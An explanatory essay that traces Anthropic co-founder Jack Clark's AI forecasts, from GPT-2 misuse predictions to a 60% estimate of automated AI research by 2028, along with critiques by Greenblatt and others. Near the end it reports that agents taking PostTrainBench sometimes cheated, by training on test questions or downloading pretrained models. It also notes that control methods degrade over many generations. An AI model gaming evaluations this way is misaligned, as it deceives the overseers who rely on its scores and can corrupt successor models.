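# Jack Clark's timelines and forecasts for powerful AI

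## Who Jack Clark is and what he expected before 2025

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the author of *Import AI*, a newsletter about AI research. Since 2025 he has made public forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. In March 2025 he forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027, and in May 2026 he gave about a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028. Before 2025 he had written about the future of AI for almost a decade, mostly without giving dates.

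Clark was a reporter before he worked in AI. The economist Tyler Cowen, introducing him in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, said he had a background in the humanities, had reported for Bloomberg and had been policy director at OpenAI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in a lecture that he had started out two decades earlier writing about data centres, become obsessed with AI, left journalism for OpenAI in 2016 and co-founded Anthropic a few years later. By 2026 he was Anthropic's head of public benefit and led the Anthropic Institute, which publishes data on how AI affects the economy, security and AI research.

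Clark's forecasts count for more than a policy specialist's guesses about technology normally would, partly because he works inside a laboratory that trains frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and partly because economists, bankers and policymakers come to hear him, as they did at the IMF. He also has an unusually long public record. His newsletter, *Import AI*, reached its 480th issue in late 2026, and in it he regularly gives his own view of why a piece of research matters. He also has a stake in being believed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in March 2025 that he tends to ignore statements with this much hype about the future, especially from laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence US policy, but that the newsletter made him take Clark more seriously than many other sources.

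### What the forecasts are about

Anthropic's term for the AI it expects is "powerful AI". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defined it in October 2024 in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition in a later one, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei had in mind a model probably similar in form to existing language models, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
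- It can use every channel open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and does them alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
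- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one, as people do.

Amodei summarizes the definition as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A model must meet all of the criteria, so one that proves hard theorems but cannot finish a week-long project without help does not qualify, and neither does a brilliant model that is too expensive to run in large numbers. The definition's only date is in its estimate of millions of copies, which Amodei based on the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

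In Clark's 2026 forecast, automated AI research means a frontier model that can train a more powerful successor with "no-human-involved", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. This is narrower than powerful AI, which covers most intellectual work. A system could automate AI research and still be unable to write good novels. It is harder to imagine a system with all of Amodei's properties that couldn't automate AI research, because it would be better than the best humans at programming, mathematics and engineering, and AI research consists largely of those.

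In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The term describes this process rather than a level of ability. Clark distinguished two senses of it in a June 2026 interview with the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots*, available as The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. In the first, an AI company gets compounding returns because its own models make its staff more productive, which Clark thought was clearly happening. In the second, an AI system that is given computing power builds itself without help, which had not happened by then. Only the second sense requires automated AI research, and neither requires powerful AI.

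Much of the argument over timelines, or when people expect AI to reach some level, also draws on a measure called the time horizon. The research group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Amodei cited a METR result of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The model fails about half of the tasks that take people that long, so nobody could rely on it for a four-hour job. The figure also doesn't measure how long the model runs.

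### From 2016 to the release of GPT-2

Clark's earliest dated statement is a private message of 2 August 2016, in which he wrote that he was leaving Bloomberg because "AI is more important than anything else". Joe Weisenthal, a former colleague and a host of *Odd Lots*, read it out on the programme. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, Clark recalled that he had spent two years printing out research papers and charting their results. Scores in image recognition, Atari games, sound and video were all rising along what looked like the start of the same exponential curve. He concluded that AI was a general-purpose technology at the very beginning of its development. Weisenthal called this "one of the calls of the century", which is fair as a description of the career decision, but the forecast had no date or threshold, so nothing could have proved it wrong by any particular year.

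A time limit first appears in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a February 2018 report with 26 authors, of whom Clark was third and Amodei last. It considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, that is, by early 2023. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and some new ones possible. Its examples included automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for one particular victim), impersonation with synthetic speech, automated hacking, targeted propaganda and swarms of small drones.

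This is hard to score, because "plausible in the next 5 years" is a rule for choosing topics and doesn't predict any particular event. The kinds of threat were well chosen. The timing looks early for at least one of them, since Clark said the cyber capabilities of AI systems had "now arrived" in June 2026, more than three years after the window closed. Brundage and colleagues were cautious about AI in general, and warned readers not to count on significant near-term progress in any given task. For the long run, they cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought it more likely than not that AI would exceed humans at every task surveyed within fifty years, but they treated the consequences of that as outside their scope. They also noted that the co-authors still disagreed about a good deal, so the report can't be read as Clark's personal view.

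GPT-2 was a more practical test. OpenAI announced the language model, which could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It released the smallest version immediately but held back the larger ones for fear that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The full version came out nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), again with Clark as third author, reported what OpenAI saw in between. The model could mislead people. When researchers at Cornell University selected its best fake news stories, readers rated those from the two larger versions about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. But when OpenAI monitored public forums, it found people discussing misuse and almost no evidence of actual misuse, and the discussion had declined by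 mid-May.

Solaiman and colleagues therefore revised the forecast within the year, writing that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, who are difficult to observe. It was still difficult to get convincing messages out of the model without close human supervision, which gave someone a reason to build an easy public interface. They predicted that such an interface would let people with no skill misuse the model, and that prediction has held up well. They wrote that it was hard to predict when this would happen.

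Five years later, in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) went through the February 2019 list and found that every item on it had come true, but mostly with much better systems that appeared much later, and with less effect than OpenAI had feared. Nobody had listed the most disruptive use by then, which was people flooding the internet with low-grade text to make money. Misuse had grown along with simple interfaces such as ChatGPT, but he and his colleagues had started by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do. He also thought they had run too few experiments to back up their claims.

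Clark's general conclusion was that people in his field can often tell what will happen but have "a poor record" on when it will happen, at what scale and how severely. He compared them to a trader who is right about the market but goes bankrupt waiting. Clark is assessing his own work here, and he gives no count of incidents to support his assessment. But it is easier to believe because it is unflattering about his field's ability to predict timing, which is what timelines depend on.

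It also changed his views on policy. If the timing of a risk is unknowable, a law designed for one expected future may do damage before that future arrives, and governments seldom give up powers once they have them. Delay would not have helped much either. Clark estimated that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later. He now disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide. The 2019 recommendation he still defended was that governments should systematically measure what AI systems can do, which he had argued for in testimony to Congress and at the international AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

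### Hidden abilities and faster progress, 2022 to 2024

Some of Clark's expectations concerned society and were too vague to test. In November 2022, in a passage that Willison quoted, he predicted "endless political battles" in the coming years over which biases AI models should display. He also made a claim about the models themselves in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, saying that GPT-4, like GPT-3, had a "capability overhang", meaning abilities that neither its makers nor its users had yet found. He expected people to discover these abilities over the following years, and said that until then nobody could know the full range of possible misuse.

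GPT-3 gave his claim some support. OpenAI released the model in 2020. By Clark's later account, the discovery that it could simulate how people respond to political polls came in 2022, and the discovery that it could predict the results of opinion surveys came in 2023. Still, the claim can't be disproved, because each new discovery confirms it and a long stretch without any might just mean that other abilities remain hidden. The claim is indirectly useful for forecasting. If a model's abilities come to light years after its release, then a list of what AI can do today is probably too short.

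In June 2024, Clark also wrote about self-improving AI, without predicting when it would arrive. The scholar Milton Mueller had argued that machines do not evolve, and Clark replied that this was true at the time but unlikely to stay true. He thought an AI system might well come to retrain itself, and saw nothing in the technology that would prevent systems from improving themselves at machine speed.

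About ten weeks after writing that his field was bad at timing, Clark made his most testable prediction of the period. He was discussing the AI Scientist, a program from Sakana AI and several universities that generated research ideas, ran the experiments in code and wrote the papers, for $10 to $15 each. The papers were of doubtful quality and sometimes contained invented experimental details. But Clark pointed out in *Import AI 383* that language models had barely been able to write a paragraph five years earlier. He predicted that by the summer of 2026 an AI system using tools would produce at least one "genuinely interesting" research paper from start to finish.

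Clark's prediction was right in substance. By October 2026 he was describing AI as working at the frontier of science, "sometimes autonomously", and listing proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems in which AI had in many cases supplied the core insight. A few issues later, in *Import AI 480*, he reported that an AI science company had proved a conjecture in quantum physics. Whether the prediction came true by its deadline depends on how much human steering "start to finish" allows. As late as June 2026 he told *Odd Lots* that Anthropic's research agents did well when a scientist gave them directions but drifted into formulaic work when they chose their own.

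In the next issue, Clark predicted that within "a couple of years" Chinese companies would regularly get better use out of their chips than Western laboratories, by both published and "informally known" figures. Outsiders cannot look up the informal figures, so they cannot fully check the forecast. In the autumn, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 60% on a new set of olympiad mathematics problems, while most other models scored 30% or less. Clark wrote in *Import AI 388* that he expected newer models of the same type to do substantially better, but he only asked whether the best would reach 90% or 70% the following year.

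Clark was much bolder in December, just after OpenAI announced o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before it answers. In *Import AI 395*, Clark (2024) reported its results: 88% on a test of graduate-level science questions, a rating that would place it 175th among competitive programmers on the site Codeforces, and 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems where the previous best was 2%. He predicted that AI progress would be faster in 2025 than in 2024, despite newspaper reports that it was hitting a wall, because developers could now combine gains from longer reasoning with gains from larger models. He wrote that "basically no one" was allowing for how drastic the change would be. His one caveat was cost, since the best-scoring version of o3 used 170 times as much computing power as the cheaper one.

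The claim gives a year and a direction but no way to measure "faster". The Decoder's *AI progress in 2025 will be "even more dramatic," says Anthropic co-founder* noted that Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model of its own, so Clark was not advertising his employer's products. The mechanism he described spread quickly. Within five weeks, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, and Clark was writing that anyone could now use R1's output to turn other models into reasoners. The four-hour time horizon that Amodei cited for Opus 4.5 also fits a year of rapid progress, though a single measurement can't show whether the pace had increased.

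In June 2026, Clark said he had been a "technological pessimist" among his colleagues. He had thought AI would keep improving, but not that it would have "functionally automated all of coding" by then, which surprised him. This is his recollection, and no figure from the time supports it. If it is accurate, he expected technical progress to come later than it did, after he and his colleagues had expected social harm from GPT-2 too early.

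Clark does not name a year for powerful AI in any of these texts, from the 2016 message to the issue on o3. His tone in December 2024 was urgent, but he made a forecast only about the pace of progress over the next twelve months.

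## The claim that powerful AI would come in late 2026 or early 2027

Amodei gave a year for powerful AI before Clark did. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he wrote that it "could come as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. Over the next year, Anthropic and Clark repeated roughly the same date with very different degrees of confidence. If powerful AI has not arrived by the middle of 2027, some of these statements will have been more wrong than others.

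The claim became stronger in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its plan for AI. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In announcing the submission on its website, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this forecast to Amodei's essay, but it had turned his earliest plausible date into the expected one and left out the possibility that powerful AI would take much longer.

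Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared these wordings in November 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He thought "we expect" sounded like a probability above 50%, and "could" like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. The second figure may be too high. People often say that something could happen as early as a certain year when they think the chance is one in ten, and Amodei's 2024 sentence is compatible with that usage.

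The submission also contained a much firmer sentence: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took this to imply maybe an 80% chance by then, and so probably a decent chance by mid-2027, but he noted that it would also be consistent with only a 25% chance by mid-2027. Anthropic's statements from a single month are therefore consistent with a probability by mid-2027 of anywhere from about 25% to more than 50%.

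Anthropic also described a slightly lower bar than Amodei had. Its submission referred to abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, where he had written "smarter than", and its list of properties left out the millions of copies and the superhuman speed. But the submission kept the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", so the company could hardly argue later that it had meant something much weaker.

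### What Clark said in 2025

Clark had announced that in 2025 he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about their views, especially about how quickly powerful AI was arriving. Willison quoted the promise on 8 March alongside Clark's recent interview with Politico, *5 questions for jack clark* (2025). In the interview Clark said that the company had "this notion" that powerful AI systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. Apart from the word "notion", the sentence has no hedge. Clark gave this window of a few months less than a year after writing that people in his field were bad at predicting when things would happen.

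Clark's evidence was that the new reasoning models could recover from their own mistakes. In 2024, a model that went wrong would repeat the error in more complicated and expensive ways. By early 2025, it might stop after a minute or two of failed attempts, find the mistake and restart from there. This matters to the forecast because powerful AI has to work alone for days or weeks, and a system that can't catch its own errors will fail at almost any task that long. Clark also said that AI kept improving faster than experts like him expected. Neither point explains why the date should be early 2027 rather than, say, 2029.

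He was more careful in writing when he addressed Congress on 25 June 2025. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". A company may be able to build something well before it has done so, and "could" weakens the claim further. He read out nearly the same sentence at the start of the hearing, but his answers to questions varied, as the transcript shows in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025):

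- On whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, he said that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, and that companies would build extremely powerful systems in the next 18 months or so.
- A few minutes later, on the same subject, he said that very powerful systems would arrive "in single-digit years".
- On whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they use, he said that truly powerful systems might exist "in several years", and that Congress should be ready to discuss their effects on society in "3 or 4 years or so".
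- On how soon the government needed standard safety tests, he said within a year, because on his timeline "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

These answers are technically consistent. The end of 2026 is within single-digit years, and society may feel the effects of a technology long after someone builds it. But a member of Congress who heard only the first answer would have thought Clark was nearly certain about 2026, while one who heard only the third would have thought he meant 2028 or 2029. The written statement better reflects what he was prepared to defend.

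Clark gives no argument for the date in his written testimony. The closest he comes is in an addendum about DeepSeek, which reports how much several models could speed up the training of another AI model. Claude Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, achieved a median speedup of about 26%. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most advanced model in June 2025, achieved 200%, while an experienced human engineer achieved 400%. This is rapid progress on a task close to AI research, but it is only one task, and the engineer still did much better.

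In September 2025 Clark said that things were "pretty well on track". Greenblatt took this as confirmation that Anthropic still held roughly its March view, but he grouped the phrase with the weaker statements, which suggest a substantial chance of powerful AI by early 2027 rather than an expectation of it.

The following month Clark spoke at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and gave no date. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. He called himself a "true technology optimist", meaning that he expected AI to go very far very quickly, and said that he saw no technical obstacles ahead. He said he had often called Amodei over the years to say he was worried that Amodei kept being right, and Amodei would answer that there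 was very little time now.

Clark gave a better argument about timing in the speech than in the interview or the testimony. He said that AI had been useless for developing AI about four years earlier, and that two years later it sped up programmers marginally. By October 2025 it was improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". He asked where it would be in one or two years, without answering. The obvious next stage is AI that designs its own successor. Clark said he could see a path to this and was afraid of it, because developers still could not reliably get AI systems to behave as they wanted. But we can't infer how long the next stage will take from two earlier intervals of about two years, especially if designing a successor is much harder than the earlier stages.

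Clark also cited the leading laboratories' spending on infrastructure for training AI, which was tens of billions of dollars that year and which he expected to reach hundreds of billions the next. This spending shows that the laboratories believed their own forecasts. It is also weak evidence that the forecasts were right, since it would buy more computing power, which Clark credited for most of the past decade's progress.

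### Amodei's estimate in January 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be considerably further off. He saw a "decent chance" that it would come within one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would come in the next few. He did not repeat Anthropic's dates of late 2026 or early 2027, and his forecast is closer to the cautious submission of March 2025 than to the web post.

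He presented the estimate as what he had written in 2024, but the earliest date was now about a year later than it had been fifteen months before. The 2024 essay had allowed for 2026, while one to two years from January 2026 runs from early 2027 to early 2028. The change doesn't discredit a forecast with so much stated uncertainty, but a forecast is hard to prove wrong if its date stays one or two years away as time passes.

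Amodei gave more reasons than Clark had. He and his co-founders had been among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He wrote that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and now it was starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, while some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to it. He said that if this exponential improvement continued, which was not certain, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years at most. He thought even this probably underestimated the pace, because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. He wrote that in only one to two years, one generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself.

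The argument is weak in moving from the trend to the date. Test scores can rise smoothly for years without showing what score corresponds to powerful AI, and Amodei did not try to work this out. He said that exactly when powerful AI would arrive deserved an essay of its own.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's "strong belief" that the world would face a country of geniuses within a year or two, which made his "decent chance" sound nearly certain. Anthropic had also strengthened his wording on its own website, where his 2024 "could" became "we expect."

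### Whether Anthropic gains from an early date

Fundraising and lobbying, which made Willison wary of AI laboratories' forecasts, both give Anthropic a reason to name an early date. Investors will pay more for a company that is about to build something this valuable. In his testimony, Clark asked Congress for stronger controls on chip exports to China, more government testing of AI and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. Anthropic also wanted 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. These requests seem more urgent if powerful AI is 18 months away. Some of them would also help Anthropic commercially, since it competes with Chinese developers and had recently introduced versions of Claude for national security agencies.

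At the hearing, Representative Ashley Hinson asked Clark about conflicts of interest, but mainly about the influence of staff who had worked at the funder Open Philanthropy or in the Biden administration. Clark replied that Anthropic's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology, which didn't really answer her question. Nobody asked whether the company benefited from predicting an early date.

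Clark's newsletter, which led Willison to take him more seriously, is a reasonable ground for some trust. Clark has written about AI research there for years and has criticized his own earlier forecasts in it, so he has more to lose from hype than an anonymous marketing department does. Exaggerating by giving an early date is also risky, because everyone can see within two years whether it was wrong.

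Not all of Anthropic's policy advice depends on the date, either. Amodei wrote that he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away. In his October speech, Clark urged the public to force AI companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs and mental health, as well as details of misaligned systems. Someone who only wanted to promote a product would be unlikely to ask for that. Clark's conflict of interest is a good reason not to accept the date on his authority, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

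### Greenblatt's critique

Greenblatt argued against this timeline, putting the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He still thought systems at least as capable as the powerful AI Anthropic described were plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and that society was badly underprepared.

To make the forecast testable, he inferred from Amodei's description what powerful AI could do. It could do all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would. It could do nearly all the remote work of any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields. It could also do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States at once. The forecast would be clearly false if AI was obviously incapable of any of this by the start of July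 2027. He considered automating AI research the minimum requirement and the easiest to check, at least for people inside AI companies.

The July cut-off is lenient, since Greenblatt himself read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, in which case one miss would not prove its judgement bad. But he thought it very important that Anthropic admit the miss and change its views.

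Greenblatt also wanted a way to check the forecast before 2027. The only prediction he could find for an earlier date was Amodei's from March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Greenblatt believed the 90% prediction had not come true on time, and he thought it a poor measure anyway. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it probably wrote most of the code they committed.

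So he worked out milestones himself, starting from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress in which something like powerful AI arrives in September 2027. Greenblatt judged that real AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario put it in June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario's progress to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each stage had to take about 60% as long. The speeds in the table describe how much AI helps research engineers, who build the software for AI experiments. "3 times" means the help is worth as much as having them do all their work three times as fast. For October 2025 he assumed 1.3 times, which he thought was probably too high.

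| Month | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast. AI usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day, and people write very little code by hand. |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast. AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks and nearly always at tasks of a day or two. |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast. AI usually succeeds at tasks of many months and completes 90% of those that take a few weeks. With some management, it can do a junior research engineer's job. |
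| December 2026 | AI can do all or virtually all research engineering, much faster than people and on a much larger scale. |
| February 2027 | AI can do all or virtually all AI research and development. |
| March 2027 | A company finishes training powerful AI. |

He gave examples of the work he meant. In June 2026, AI would usually manage to write efficient, production-ready software for running a large DeepSeek model on Amazon's Trainium chips. By October or November, it would usually be able to rewrite the Rust compiler from scratch in another programming language, with similar performance.

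Anthropic never endorsed these milestones. They are based on fairly smooth progress, so a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could still happen even if all of them were missed, but neither Clark nor Amodei had argued for one. Both based their forecasts on steady improvement and on AI's growing help with its own development, which is what Greenblatt modelled.

Greenblatt's main argument was that the milestones were far ahead of the trends. METR's data suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half of the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR's tasks are easier to check than most real work, so he halved the time horizon to estimate how AI would do on an AI company's own engineering tasks. That gives eight hours, or one working day, whereas the milestones require AI to do the whole job by then. To grow from his starting point of 1.5 hours in October 2025 to two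 working weeks by June 2026, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. On the trend, it would double about every six months.

He thought even the trend might mislead people into expecting powerful AI too soon. METR compares AI with good software engineers, but to fully automate research engineering, AI has to beat the best ones at their hardest tasks. Some of the necessary skills will probably be especially hard to train. After AI has automated engineering, it might still take one to four years to reach powerful AI.

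Greenblatt considered several reasons why progress might beat the trend:

- AI could speed up AI research well before it automates engineering. He replied that the effect is smaller than it sounds, because making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster.
- The time horizon might start growing faster than exponentially. It would have to do so almost at once, within the next two doublings, and a simpler curve fitted the past data better.
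- Somebody might make a major breakthrough. He thought that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend came about once in ten years, and that the trend already included the smaller ones.
- Companies might learn to scale up reinforcement learning properly. He had argued against this elsewhere.

Greenblatt had more sympathy for a less formal objection. In eighteen months, AI had gone from barely being able to do software engineering on its own to being decent at many kinds of it, and every benchmark anyone could name seemed likely to be solved within a year or two. On this view, another eighteen months at the same pace might be enough, and the time horizon is too new and abstract a measure to outweigh the progress people can see. Greenblatt accepted that the time-horizon trend had a short history and that people might have noticed it partly because it happened to look neat, so he gave about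 a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026. But even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

He differed most from Clark and Amodei on this last judgement. They could be right about coding and still wrong about the date, because the rest of AI research and other intellectual work might take longer. For December 2026, he expected roughly what the table gives for March, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically managing tasks of nearly a day. He said that if AI met something like the June 2026 milestone, he would raise his estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, and would put even odds on it arriving by the start of 2031.

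Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. As far as he knew, no other AI company had an official timeline for AI of this kind, although OpenAI had recently announced a goal of automated AI research by March 2028. He knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Clark and Amodei with timelines this short, though he thought many of their colleagues had timelines that were only somewhat longer. He wanted a more precise forecast, with a stated probability and predictions for the months before the deadline.

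## The forecast of automated AI research by the end of 2028

In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May 2026, Clark put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 60%. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. Six months earlier, Greenblatt had asked Anthropic for a forecast with a stated probability, but for a different event. Clark thought a model might train its successor from start to finish "within a year or two", at least as a proof of concept with a smaller model. He thought this would be harder with frontier models because they cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard.

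If the 30% covers everything up to the end of 2027, Clark's 60% forecast for the end of 2028 implies a 30% chance that automated AI research arrives during 2028. The other 40% covers every later date and the possibility that it never happens. If 2027 ends without automated AI research, the chance for 2028 becomes the original 30% divided by the 70% that remains, or about 43%. Clark would then have to lower his 60% forecast to that figure, unless something else had made him more confident in the meantime.

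Clark described the event in more than one way. Early in the essay it is a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, and near the end it is a frontier model able to train its successor. Three days later he told Axios that it was more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so "completely autonomously". Each version describes an ability, so the forecast could come true without any company letting a model try it, which would make it hard for outsiders to check.

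### The evidence from benchmarks

Clark relied mainly on public information, so readers can examine most of his evidence. He acknowledged that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the trend across all of them.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Starting value | Latest value in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems reported in open-source software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
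| METR's time horizon | Complete tasks of a given length half of the time | About 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results using its code | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests, offline | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train small language models to do better on a given test | None given | 25% to 28%, against 51% for versions trained by people |
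| Anthropic's training test | Speed up code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

In SWE-Bench, CORE-Bench and MLE-Bench, people have already done the part of research that Clark was least sure AI could do. A SWE-Bench task starts with a bug report and ends when the software passes the project's tests. In CORE-Bench, scientists have already had the idea, designed the experiment and written the code. The AI has to install the software, run it and find the answers in the output. MLE-Bench uses machine-learning contests, whose organizers have chosen the question and the scoring rule. In a laboratory, someone has to decide which problem is worth months of work and expensive computing power, often without knowing what success would look like.

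The time horizon is better evidence that AI can work for long stretches. It rose from 30 seconds to 4 minutes, 40 minutes, 6 hours and 12 hours. Clark cited the METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra's view that about 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. He pointed out that much of an AI researcher's day goes to tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. But someone still has to notice when a model fails at a longer task.

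PostTrainBench is the closest of these tests to what Clark was forecasting, and AI did worst on it relative to people. The human score comes from the official versions of the same small models, which skilled researchers tuned for general use. The AI agent has the narrower job of raising one model's score on one benchmark, yet it reached only about half the human score. Training a frontier model is also far more expensive and complicated than tuning a small one.

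On Anthropic's own test, the models had moved far ahead of people. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 to 16.5, then 30, and then 52 with Claude Mythos Preview, while a human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. When Clark gave Congress similar figures in June 2025, a human engineer was still well ahead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, warns in a footnote that the 52-times result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and isn't a real-world training speedup.

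Clark also described an experiment in which Claude agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

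### Engineering and creativity

From this evidence Clark concluded that AI could already automate vast parts of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He argued that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it larger or give it more data, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. Much of the rest is running variations of existing experiments, and AI can choose the variations. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), come years apart. So even an uncreative AI could advance the field, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

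Investment also makes the forecast more likely to come true. OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and the startup Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. Clark thought this much investment should produce at least some progress.

He was much less sure about creativity, and he reported evidence against his own forecast. Mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems left by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and thought one of them mildly interesting. Clark said mathematics and computer science might suit AI unusually well. He also saw a "weakly bearish signal" in the fact that Move 37, a famously original move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, had not been replaced by a more impressive example of machine insight in ten years. The mathematical evidence was soon out of date, since AI was contributing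 to much more important results by the autumn.

Clark's argument is unclear about how much creativity automated AI research requires. He wrote that AI might not need radical new ideas to automate its own development, but he didn't expect this in 2027 because research needs some "creativity and heterodox insights". If an uncreative AI can train a better successor, and AI has nearly automated the engineering, then 30% for 2027 seems low. If it can't, his 60% for the end of 2028 depends on creativity he had barely seen in AI.

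If automated AI research has not arrived by the end of 2028, Clark thinks that will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" in the current approach to AI, and that people will have to invent something to get past it. Having this in writing is useful, but the conclusion is too strong. He put the chance of a miss at 40%, and one could happen for reasons that have nothing to do with creativity. A month later he and Favaro listed several: too few chips, too little electricity, or a sudden shock to the supply of either.

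### Objections to the forecast

The AI researcher Herbie Bradley accepted most of the evidence but not the conclusion. The Decoder reported that he expected models to take over the work of junior research scientists but to lack "research taste and creativity" and the ability to put together a coherent long-term research agenda. Bradley granted that more computing power could be used to search through possible ideas. But there are so many of them that creativity is an enormous shortcut, and without it he expected only a modest speedup. Clark replied that he was uncertain about exactly this, and that the evidence for paradigm-shifting insights was thin. Even if AI improved only at engineering, he expected companies to become faster and need less labour. That may be true, but it supports the importance of AI engineering rather than his 60% forecast.

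*Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, a direct reply to Clark, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 below 10%, but allowed that it was possible by 2036. Its main objection was that automating many parts of AI development is different from running all of it reliably. A system would also have to choose research directions, divide up scarce computing power, select data, diagnose failures in huge training runs and judge whether the new model was really better. Agents taking PostTrainBench had sometimes cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or downloading models already trained by others. Cheating of this kind raises the score without improving anything, and if an agent did it while training its own successor, the damage could carry over into the next model. Clark had made a similar point about safety, noting that a method for keeping AI under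 control that works 99.9% of the time works only about 60% of the time after 500 generations.

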